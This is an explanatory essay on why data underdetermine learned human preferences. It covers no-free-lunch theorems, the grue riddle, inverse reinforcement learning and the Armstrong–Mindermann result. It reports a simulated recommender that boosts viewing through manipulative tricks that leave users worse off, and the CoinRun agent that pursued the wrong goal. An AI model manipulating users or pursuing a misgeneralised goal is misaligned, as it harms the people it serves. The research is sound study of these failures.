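# How learners choose among generalisations of human preferences, and where that information comes from

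## Why data alone does not pick a generalisation

Value learning, or preference learning, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make systems infer people's wishes from evidence and act on them. The evidence may be a person's choices, examples of good conduct, ratings of a system's answers or a written instruction. People can supply only so much of it, so the system needs a general rule for situations it hasn't been shown. Any finite set of evidence fits more than one rule. This is called underdetermination, and it means that something other than the evidence has to settle which rule the system adopts.

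An assistant manages a woman's calendar. It has proposed twenty changes, each moving a meeting from 8.30 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, next to another meeting, and she has approved them all. Three explanations fit her approvals equally well. She may want her mornings free, she may want long unbroken blocks of time at any time of day, or she may take a child to school at 8.30. Then a colleague asks to move a 2 o'clock meeting to 11 in the morning, directly after a 10 o'clock meeting that cannot move. If she wants free mornings, the assistant should refuse. If she wants long blocks, it should agree, because the move leaves her whole afternoon free. If she only cares about the school run, either answer is fine.

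Here, a learner is any system that forms a general rule from limited examples, from a simple statistical model to a large language model. Each of the three rules is a candidate generalisation because it fits all the information so far and also gives answers for new cases. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one candidate when several fit. "Bias" is not a criticism here. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples.

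In Bayesian statistics the inductive bias takes the form of a prior, the probability that the learner gives to each candidate before it sees the data. Bayes' rule then reads

*P*(*h* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

where *h* is a candidate and *D* the data. The term *P*(*D* | *h*), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these data if *h* is the right rule. The learner multiplies likelihood by prior for every candidate and then scales the results so that they add up to one.

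Suppose the assistant gives prior probabilities of 0.6 to free mornings, 0.3 to long blocks and 0.1 to the school run, and that under each rule she would approve any one of the twenty changes with probability 0.9. The likelihood of twenty approvals is then 0.9 to the twentieth power, about 0.122, under every rule. Multiplying each prior by this likelihood gives 0.073, 0.036 and 0.012, and scaling these to sum to 1 returns the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two thousand more approvals of the same kind would not change the two-to-one odds favouring free mornings over long blocks.

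One answer to the colleague's request would shift the odds more, because data shift the odds only when the candidates give them different probabilities. If the probability that she approves the request is 0.1 under free mornings, 0.9 under long blocks and 0.5 under the school run, her approval would move the probabilities of the three candidates to about 0.16, 0.71 and 0.13.

The prior came from outside the twenty approvals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake, but one who doesn't know this has no reason to.

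### A learner without bias

Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no leanings of its own, relying only on data, cannot generalise at all. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates why with a learner that has to work out which bowls of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds. If every way of marking the eight kinds "tasty" or "not tasty" counts as a possible rule, there are 256 rules. After the learner has tried six kinds, four rules are still consistent with the results. Two of them mark the seventh kind tasty and two do not, and the same is true of the eighth.

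When a learner has only a list of past yes-or-no answers, the possible rules that fit them split evenly on every unseen case, however many cases there are. Reversing a fitting rule's answer on one unseen case, and changing nothing else, produces another rule that fits equally well, because the data don't include that case. The fitting rules therefore come in pairs, one for yes and one for no, and a vote among them always ties. A further example settles the case it concerns and eliminates half the rules, but every other unseen case remains tied.

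When several rules fit the data equally well, we can measure how much more information is needed to choose among them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. With ten unseen yes/no cases, 2^10 = 1,024 rules still fit the data, and choosing one takes 10 bits. More data about cases the learner has already seen provide none of those bits.

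*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) uses this kind of count to build a general measure of how much inductive bias a task requires. The measure is the negative logarithm of the fraction of hypotheses fitting the training data that also generalise well. If only one of the 1,024 rules generalises well, the result is again 10 bits. If one mistake in the ten new cases is allowed, eleven rules qualify and the requirement drops to about 6.5 bits. On this account, training data and bias can partly replace each other, so a learner with fewer examples needs a stronger bias to do equally well.

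A follow-up, *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024), applies the measure to particular models. Different models trained on the same task mostly provided similar amounts of bias. Several simple models provided 0 bits because models picked at random from the same hypothesis space did better. The simple models still had leanings, but these didn't help with the task. Calculating the amount of bias requires test cases with known right answers, which are easy to get for labelled pictures and much harder to get for a person's wishes about situations she has not met.

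### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Mitchell's argument leaves open the possibility that one bias is better than all the others, and that mathematics could show which. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert ruled out the simplest version of this idea in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He compared learning methods by their errors on cases outside the training data, and showed that all methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally.

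In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's oatmeal example, someone guesses each morning for three days whether the oats will be tasty, using only the results of the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method, sensible or perverse, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is therefore wrong half the time, the same as guessing by coin flip.

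The result applies even to methods that nobody would use in practice. In cross-validation, a standard procedure, a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the learning method that best predicts that part. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst, yet the two procedures perform equally well on Wolpert's average.

How much this matters depends on whether it makes sense to average over all labellings equally. Following earlier critics, Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody can learn anything in a world where every labelling of unseen cases is equally likely, and that Wolpert gave no good reason to start from such a world. They defend a weaker claim that does not rely on the average: any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) describes the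 even distribution as a tool for proofs, not a claim about the world. He insists that a method succeeds to the extent that it matches the problems people actually give it, and that knowing only that real problems are not evenly distributed does not tell anyone which method to use.

Mitchell showed that a learner must have a bias. Wolpert showed that logic and probability alone cannot justify that bias, so its justification has to rest on some knowledge or assumption about the problems at hand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider this less alarming than it sounds. They describe many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that limits the rules under consideration. One can prove that such an algorithm does well relative to the model, and the person who chose the model is responsible for justifying it.

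In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic that one bias can work nearly everywhere. They measure datasets by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Almost all the datasets in Wolpert's average are incompressible noise, but real datasets have structure that can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also turned tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that the networks would generalise. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complicated ones, and even untrained language models showed the same bias.

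Those measurements of real datasets are good evidence for a broad bias towards simplicity, but that bias does little to help choose a rule for the calendar. "Keep mornings free", "keep long blocks" and "keep the school run free" are about equally short, and which one is right depends on a fact about one woman's life.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman identified a deeper problem with simplicity in the 1940s and 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the standard form of his riddle. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald dug up after *t*. The calendar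 example has the same problem, because "mornings free until the end of this year, afternoons free from then on" also fits all twenty approvals.

Whether "green" or "grue" (green if examined before *t*, otherwise blue) needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) shows that for any theory that fits the data, however odd, one can invent a language that expresses it in a single short statement. So "prefer the simplest rule" cannot pick a generalisation until someone has fixed the language in which to measure simplicity, and that choice is itself an inductive bias.

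Goodman's own answer was that people favour "green" because it is more entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. This is a plausible account of what people do, but it does not show that the habit is a good one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to deep learning, interprets Goodman as conceding that entrenchment might reflect an accident of history. This may be less of a problem for preferences than for gemstones. The colour of an emerald does not depend on human vocabulary, but people's constant use of a phrase like "the school run" is some evidence that they care about the school run.

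No solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance. Scorzato proposes comparing theories only in formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, so that a theory no longer counts as simple just because it is written in terms of a single made-up variable. For human preferences, this approach would depend entirely on measurement, which is the hardest part of working with preferences.

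### What is different about preferences

We can check whether emeralds are green or grue by waiting until *t* and looking, and a weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right. But if the assistant refuses the colleague's request, nobody sees whether agreeing would have given the woman a free afternoon. She may not notice the refusal, and her silence would be consistent with every candidate generalisation.

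De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the fact that people care about many outcomes they never get to show an attitude towards. Some of these, such as new technologies and unprecedented disasters, have no earlier cases to learn from. He thinks the problem can be solved because values are related as means and ends. He knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone values, such as health. This reasoning works well where the deeper value is obvious, but it is less reliable for the calendar, where the deeper value is in dispute. It also assumes that a person's wishes form a sensible hierarchy, which is a further inductive bias, though quite possibly a good one.

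A second difference is that there may be no right answer yet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies sixty years of survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. In 1964 Converse found that when researchers asked the same person the same political question months apart, the two answers often had little to do with each other. Many respondents had no opinion and gave one anyway. Other people form a view on the spot from whatever is in front of them, so describing the same odds as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate" leads to different choices. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing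 any group of raters would flip some close verdicts, so this figure does not measure how often raters lacked an opinion. The paper accepts that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Its concern is with unfamiliar and value-laden cases, which are the ones where a learner most needs to generalise.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interacting with the system. An assistant that keeps the woman's mornings free for a year may lead her to prefer them that way. Her later approvals would then seem to confirm the assistant's rule, even though the rule helped produce them.

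Twenty approvals do not settle which of the three rules is right, so that information has to come from elsewhere. The assistant could observe more of what the woman does, such as where she drives at 8.30, but a person's behaviour is consistent with many different goals unless one also assumes something about her beliefs and mistakes. The assistant's developers could add training examples on which the three rules disagree. The learning procedure may favour one kind of rule, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the assistant is a language model, it has already learned from a large amount of human writing, some of it by working parents, why people tend to keep their mornings free. The woman could also write down her reason, or the assistant could ask her for it.

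## What behaviour reveals about preferences, and what it leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard technical method for inferring what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation and action is, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics to study how people make choices over time.

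A reward function is useful because it can carry over to situations in which nobody has observed the person. When a road closes, a system that has learned how a driver weighs time against traffic and hills can plan another route, whereas one that only copies the driver's turns has nothing to copy. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

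Most versions of the method infer people's wishes from their actions by assuming that they choose the best available action, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones.

### What further observation can settle

Suppose a man drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening, and assume for now that he always chooses what he wants most. In the morning, coffee may be worth 1 to him and tea 0, or 10 and 0, or 11 and 10. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which behaviour is best in any environment. No experiment can detect such a change, but it doesn't matter because it only changes the units. A reward function that rates everything equally also fits whatever he does, however long he is observed,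 because someone who doesn't care may do anything.

A person's past choices may not show what he would choose in a situation he has never faced. He may drink tea rather than coffee in the evening because he prefers the taste, or because he wants less caffeine late in the day. Offering him decaffeinated coffee one evening would help separate these explanations. Amin and Singh show that if an experimenter could freely change how actions lead to outcomes, a small number of experiments would recover the reward function as fully as theoretically possible. Real experimenters have less freedom, but they can still choose the tests that rule out the most explanations.

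A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines as

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the situation that follows. The discount factor *γ* sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. The new reward function adds a bonus on arrival in a situation and subtracts it at the next step, adjusted for discounting. The additions and subtractions cancel, so the best course of action stays the same.

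*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both conclude that behaviour in a single environment determines rewards only up to potential shaping. The second adds that behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards in cases that never arise. According to earlier work reviewed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), observing the same person in several environments can narrow down the possible rewards. So if someone always chooses well, observing them in enough different environments can in principle reveal most of what matters about their preferences.

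### Planners and rewards

People do not always choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about someone whose degree of rationality is unknown. They describe a human as a pair. The reward function *R* contains everything the person wants. The planner *p* contains their reasoning, skill, false beliefs and biases, and turns *R* into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

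*p*(*R*) = π

They then assume, unrealistically, that the observer knows both the policy and the environment perfectly. That is enough to predict everything the person will do, so watching longer would add nothing. The observer must still split the policy π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R*, and any pair with *p*(*R*) = π is compatible with the behaviour.

Their first theorem has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner outputs π no matter which reward function it receives. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to produce that policy. This is true by definition.

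The first part of the proof means that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Even a reward function that ranks seawater above every other drink is compatible with the man's choices of coffee and tea, provided that his planner ignores that function. Offering him decaffeinated coffee no longer helps, because his response becomes another part of π, and the same proof applies to the longer policy.

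An assistant might still hope to act in a way that is tolerable whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how limited this hope is. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that this one earns:

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*)

Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

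Suppose the assistant has to pour the man one drink, either coffee or tea, and that rewards run from −1 to 1. Its regret is greatest, at 2, when it pours a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always pours coffee, this happens when he loves tea and hates coffee. If it tosses a coin instead, it earns 0 on average in that case, where tea would have earned 1, so its expected regret is 1, half the maximum. No other strategy has a better worst case.

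This bound concerns the worst case over every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't tell us how likely a bad result is. In a published review of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially this result, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their newer claim about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that giving simple explanations more weight doesn't work here, although it is the usual way around no-free-lunch results, which treat every possibility alike.

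### Four explanations of the same drinks

The argument relies on three "degenerate" pairs of a planner and a reward function, which fit any behaviour perfectly and explain nothing about it. The first pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The second gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its anti-greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The third gives 0 to everything, and its indifferent planner carries out the person's policy regardless of reward.

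Another, more ordinary possibility is that the man prefers coffee at any hour but wrongly believes that a cup in the evening will keep him awake. His planner would then be sensible apart from one false belief, and it would choose the same drinks.

| Explanation | Morning reward (coffee, tea) | Evening reward (coffee, tea) | What an assistant maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Coffee, then tea |
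| Anti-greedy planner | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Tea, then coffee |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Sensible planner with a false belief | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Coffee both times |

All four explanations predict the man's choices equally well, but an assistant would treat him differently depending on which one it accepted. The greedy explanation rules out mistakes, although it looks harmless in this case. If he put salt in his coffee instead of sugar, it would imply that he wanted salt.

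Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what can go wrong when a system optimises for what people do instead of what they want. A recommendation system chose one of 1,000 videos each day for a simulated user, who was more likely to finish a video if it suited their tastes or used tricks that worked on them, such as cliff-hangers. A system that knew everything about the users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with about 46% for one that went only by their tastes. But the first system left users worse off than if they had spent the time on something else, at about −2.4 on a scale where that alternative was 0, while the second left them better off, at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the scale and the strength of the tricks, so we can learn little about real viewers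 from the exact figures. The gap arises because the simulation specifies in advance which influences count as tastes and which as tricks, and a record of viewing times doesn't include those labels.

### Why the shortest description does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy, and this step adds little to the program's length. So no compatible pair can have a much lower complexity than the policy.

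The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to build any of them. Those instructions could be, for example, "reward 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 otherwise" followed by "take the action with the highest reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most some small constant.

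It is also hard to distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposites by simplicity. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that negates the reward function and then does what *p* would do. If *p*(*R*) = π, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = π too, because the two negations cancel. Two extra minus signs add very little to a program's length, so every plausible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite.

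Opposite wishes can explain the same behaviour even without such an odd planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold those two cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and in both cases Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs. The call alone doesn't show which explanation is right, though access to her reasoning might.

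All of this depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which "00" stands for the man's true planner and reward function, and there the right answer would be the shortest. Simplicity in general faces the same difficulty, known from the "grue" problem. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations used to build the degenerate pairs add little to a program's length, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. For this reason, they call two of their claims "semi-formal". The first is that degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and the second is that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Both can be proved once someone fixes a language and decides how large a difference in length to ignore.

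To conclude that a preference for simplicity leads away from the right answer, one also has to show that the pair people would consider reasonable is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give three arguments for it, but they do not prove it.

One reason to doubt that there is a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour is that human bias takes a lot of detail to describe. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how someone turns preferences into choices would have to include the size of every such effect. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles in 1974, their participants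 gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the answer depends on who is asked and when, it must contain information that is not in the behaviour. The last reason is that people have looked for a simple method for a very long time without finding one.

The NeurIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but expected the central claim to hold and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help, because an appendix to the paper sketches a proof that the degenerate pairs are still among the simplest when the measure also counts a program's running time.

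### The information argument

Armstrong later gave a shorter version of the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, even if we know how they would behave in every possible situation. Gorman and Armstrong write this as

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π)

where *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, measured in bits.

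The inequality follows from the fact that the inference works in only one direction. Anyone who knows the planner and the reward function can calculate the policy. Uncertainty about the pair is therefore equal to uncertainty about the policy plus whatever uncertainty about the pair remains once the policy is known:

*H*(*R*, *p*) = *H*(π) + *H*(*R*, *p* | π)

If the four explanations of the man's drinks were the only candidates and were equally likely, the last term would be 2 bits. Observing his behaviour could not supply those bits, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour. They have to come from assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

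Excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only two bits, and Armstrong agrees that this is very little information. But he worries that slightly less degenerate pairs would then take their place, such as one that combines the greedy explanation for mornings with the indifferent one for evenings. He thinks anyone who excluded all of these would have more or less written out the right answer by hand.

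### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the arguments for the conjecture show only that the true pair is complicated, not that it is more complicated than the shortest way of generating the policy. Human behaviour is itself extremely complicated, and the shortest program that reproduces what a person does may be one that models their actual wishes and applies their actual habits of thought to them. The degenerate pairs are built from a description of the policy. If the shortest such description already contains the true pair, every degenerate pair is slightly longer than the true one, and a strict preference for short programs picks the true pair.

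This also weakens the information argument. A pair can contain information that the policy lacks even if its shortest description is no longer than the policy's. For example, any program that generates the policy includes facts that the policy doesn't, such as how the program works, but the length of the shortest such program is, by definition, the policy's complexity.

Kokotajlo's second objection is that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws of nature with initial conditions. Degenerate explanations are possible there too, with empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that happens. The true laws are complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them. If facts like these show that simplicity can't identify human preferences, they should also show that it can't identify the laws of physics, which few people would accept.

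Armstrong replied to the first objection with an analogy. Suppose two compressed files unpack to the same picture, but one also unpacks to a second, very detailed picture. That file must be larger unless the second picture can be derived simply from the first. The first picture stands for the policy, and the second for a complete record of which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Kokotajlo answered that Armstrong was assuming the point in dispute, because the record of mistakes might well follow simply from the policy. Armstrong conceded that it might, but he thinks this is less likely because nobody has found a simple derivation.

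Armstrong answers that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally good for predicting. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, so its predictions never differ from those of Einstein's theory. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable in this way, because an assistant could act very differently depending on which set it pursued. Kokotajlo responded that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, which requires the right division between laws and conditions. This makes the two cases more alike, but a physicist can often create the different conditions and see what happens. Nobody can run an experiment that removes a person's mistakes and keeps their wishes the same without first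 deciding which is which.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproven, and it seems hard to test directly, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. But his reply does not affect the first theorem, and it offers only limited protection against the reversed pair. If each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, and reversing the signs adds ten bits, then the odds in favour of the true pair are 1,024 to 1, provided it is the shorter one. As with the calendar, observing more behaviour will not change these odds.

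Kokotajlo himself suspects, for a different reason, that simplicity is not enough. The shortest description of what a brain does may have many components and no clean division into planner and reward function. People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should correct for.

A deeper dispute is whether a true pair exists. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong's reply to a commenter called Veedrac, treats preferences as an interpretation that people place on one another's behaviour. Veedrac disagreed, comparing preferences to temperature. We can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, but some things are still objectively hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argued, people objectively like some things more than others, whatever mathematical function we use to represent this. Armstrong answered that an observer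 with no human instincts would not attribute any specific set of preferences to us. On either view, a record of behaviour is not enough. If Veedrac is right, the missing information is a fact about people's minds, which studying brains or feelings might supply. If Armstrong is right, it depends on a choice about how to interpret people.

### Who supplies the missing information

The most common normative assumption in practice is noisy rationality, under which people usually choose better options but sometimes do not. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the probability of choosing an action *a* in a situation *s* is

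π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/σ)

where *Q* is the total value of the action, including its later consequences, σ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the available actions *a*′. If the man chooses coffee on nine mornings out of ten, this formula implies that coffee is worth about 2.2σ more to him than tea, since 2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9.

The choice of tea on the tenth morning can be explained in three ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat the person as choosing perfectly well for reasons the researcher can't see, such as a sore throat that made tea more appealing. Machine learning researchers usually build in a preference for varying one's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same formula as a model of someone who plans imperfectly. All three explanations produce the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the data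 whether the tea was a mistake.

Noisy rationality handles occasional random mistakes well, but the more consistently someone makes a mistake, the more it looks like a preference. If the man drank coffee on 99 evenings out of 100 out of habit, and slept badly each time, the formula would imply that he strongly prefers drinking it, by about 4.6σ. A good fit to the data doesn't rule out this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this kind of model can account for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, and that the reward function it finds need not be the person's own.

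The researcher who chooses the model supplies the information here, often with help from psychology. Skalse and Abate review attempts to make the models more realistic, for example by allowing people to overvalue immediate rewards or to dislike risk. In one of these, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. But calculating such errors requires knowing the right rewards in advance. If someone takes a smaller reward today over a larger one next month, the choice doesn't establish whether this is a weakness or what they prefer. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the behavioural model from data instead, but had significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

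Another source of information is the judgement of ordinary people. Most people agree that someone who salts their coffee has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement must depend on shared normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to human observers too and observation alone can't produce it. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* attributes these assumptions to evolution, which gave people similar machinery for understanding one another. An AI system without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

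Gorman and Armstrong say such a system would need to be told, for example, that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that a person's moral values may take priority over their tastes in food. They think that a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, and that programmers often add items without noticing, when they correct an "obvious" error or attach an "obvious" label to an example. In those cases the programmers and the people who label the data supply the information. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a shortcut for a system that understands human concepts, by pointing it to a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the findings as roughly true. Psychologists would then supply most of the information, and whoever chose the collection would supply the rest.

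Shared judgements work best for clear mistakes, and people agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The conclusions of a system that relies on common sense therefore depend on whose judgements it uses.

De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes using the links between means and ends to infer one value from another. His proposal extends Bayesian theory of mind, a method that infers the beliefs and desires that best explain someone's actions, given what the observer already knows about them. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A standard method might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A system that represents why she does it could conclude that she wants to avoid the flu, and predict that she will value other things that help her avoid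 it.

He calculates the value of an outcome by adding its value in itself to the difference the person believes it makes to other outcomes they care about. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying healthy is worth 0. She believes that her risk is 20% without the vaccine and 5% with it. If being vaccinated has no value to her in itself, its total value is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she believed that she was already immune, its total value would be 0.

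For this calculation, the system needs to know what Miriam believes and at least some of what she values for its own sake. She could supply both by talking about them, and facts about what nearly everyone values would fill some of the gaps. The system must also assume that her values form a sensible hierarchy. De Font-Reaulx supports this assumption with evidence from neuroscience that the brain calculates expected values, which is a reason to think it approximately true of people in general. It is still an assumption about the planner, and the first theorem applies without it. Even if the assumption holds, Miriam's vaccination is consistent with other aims, such as satisfying her employer or protecting an elderly relative.

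If the man who drinks tea in the evening says that coffee would keep him awake, a system of this kind could infer that he values his sleep, and could also notice that his belief is false. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a smoker who wrongly thinks that smoking is almost harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should serve what such a person wants now or what they would want if they knew the facts. The man's assistant would serve tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

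## How training examples separate candidate values

Training examples separate two candidate generalisations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, only where their predictions differ. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of *h*₁ over *h*₂ by the likelihood ratio, *P*(*D* | *h*₁) / *P*(*D* | *h*₂), which measures how strongly the data *D* favour *h*₁.

A thousand more approvals like the calendar assistant's first twenty would have a likelihood ratio of 1, because "keep mornings free" and "keep long blocks" predict each of them equally well. The developers could learn more from five requests like the colleague's, which the woman should refuse if she wants free mornings and accept if she wants long blocks. If 10% of her answers are slips and she accepts all five, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of long blocks by 0.9/0.1, or 9, giving a combined likelihood ratio of 9 to the fifth power, about 59,000 to 1. The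 assistant's odds would go from two to one for free mornings to nearly 30,000 to 1 for long blocks.

One refusal among the five would reduce the ratio to 9 cubed, or 729. The calculation also assumes that her slips are independent. If there were a 10% chance that she had misread all five requests in the same way, her five answers together would give a ratio of only 9, the same as a single answer. The requests also separate some candidates better than others. If she only cares about the school run, she would accept each request about half the time, so five acceptances favour long blocks over the school run by only 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19 to 1.

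### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on training examples that fail to separate two goals uses the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it from the images on the screen. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Software generated many varied levels, so the network had to learn general skills, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same reward.

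Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an imperfect version of their intended goal. In CoinRun, the reward matched the goal the researchers intended, but the agent still learned a different one.

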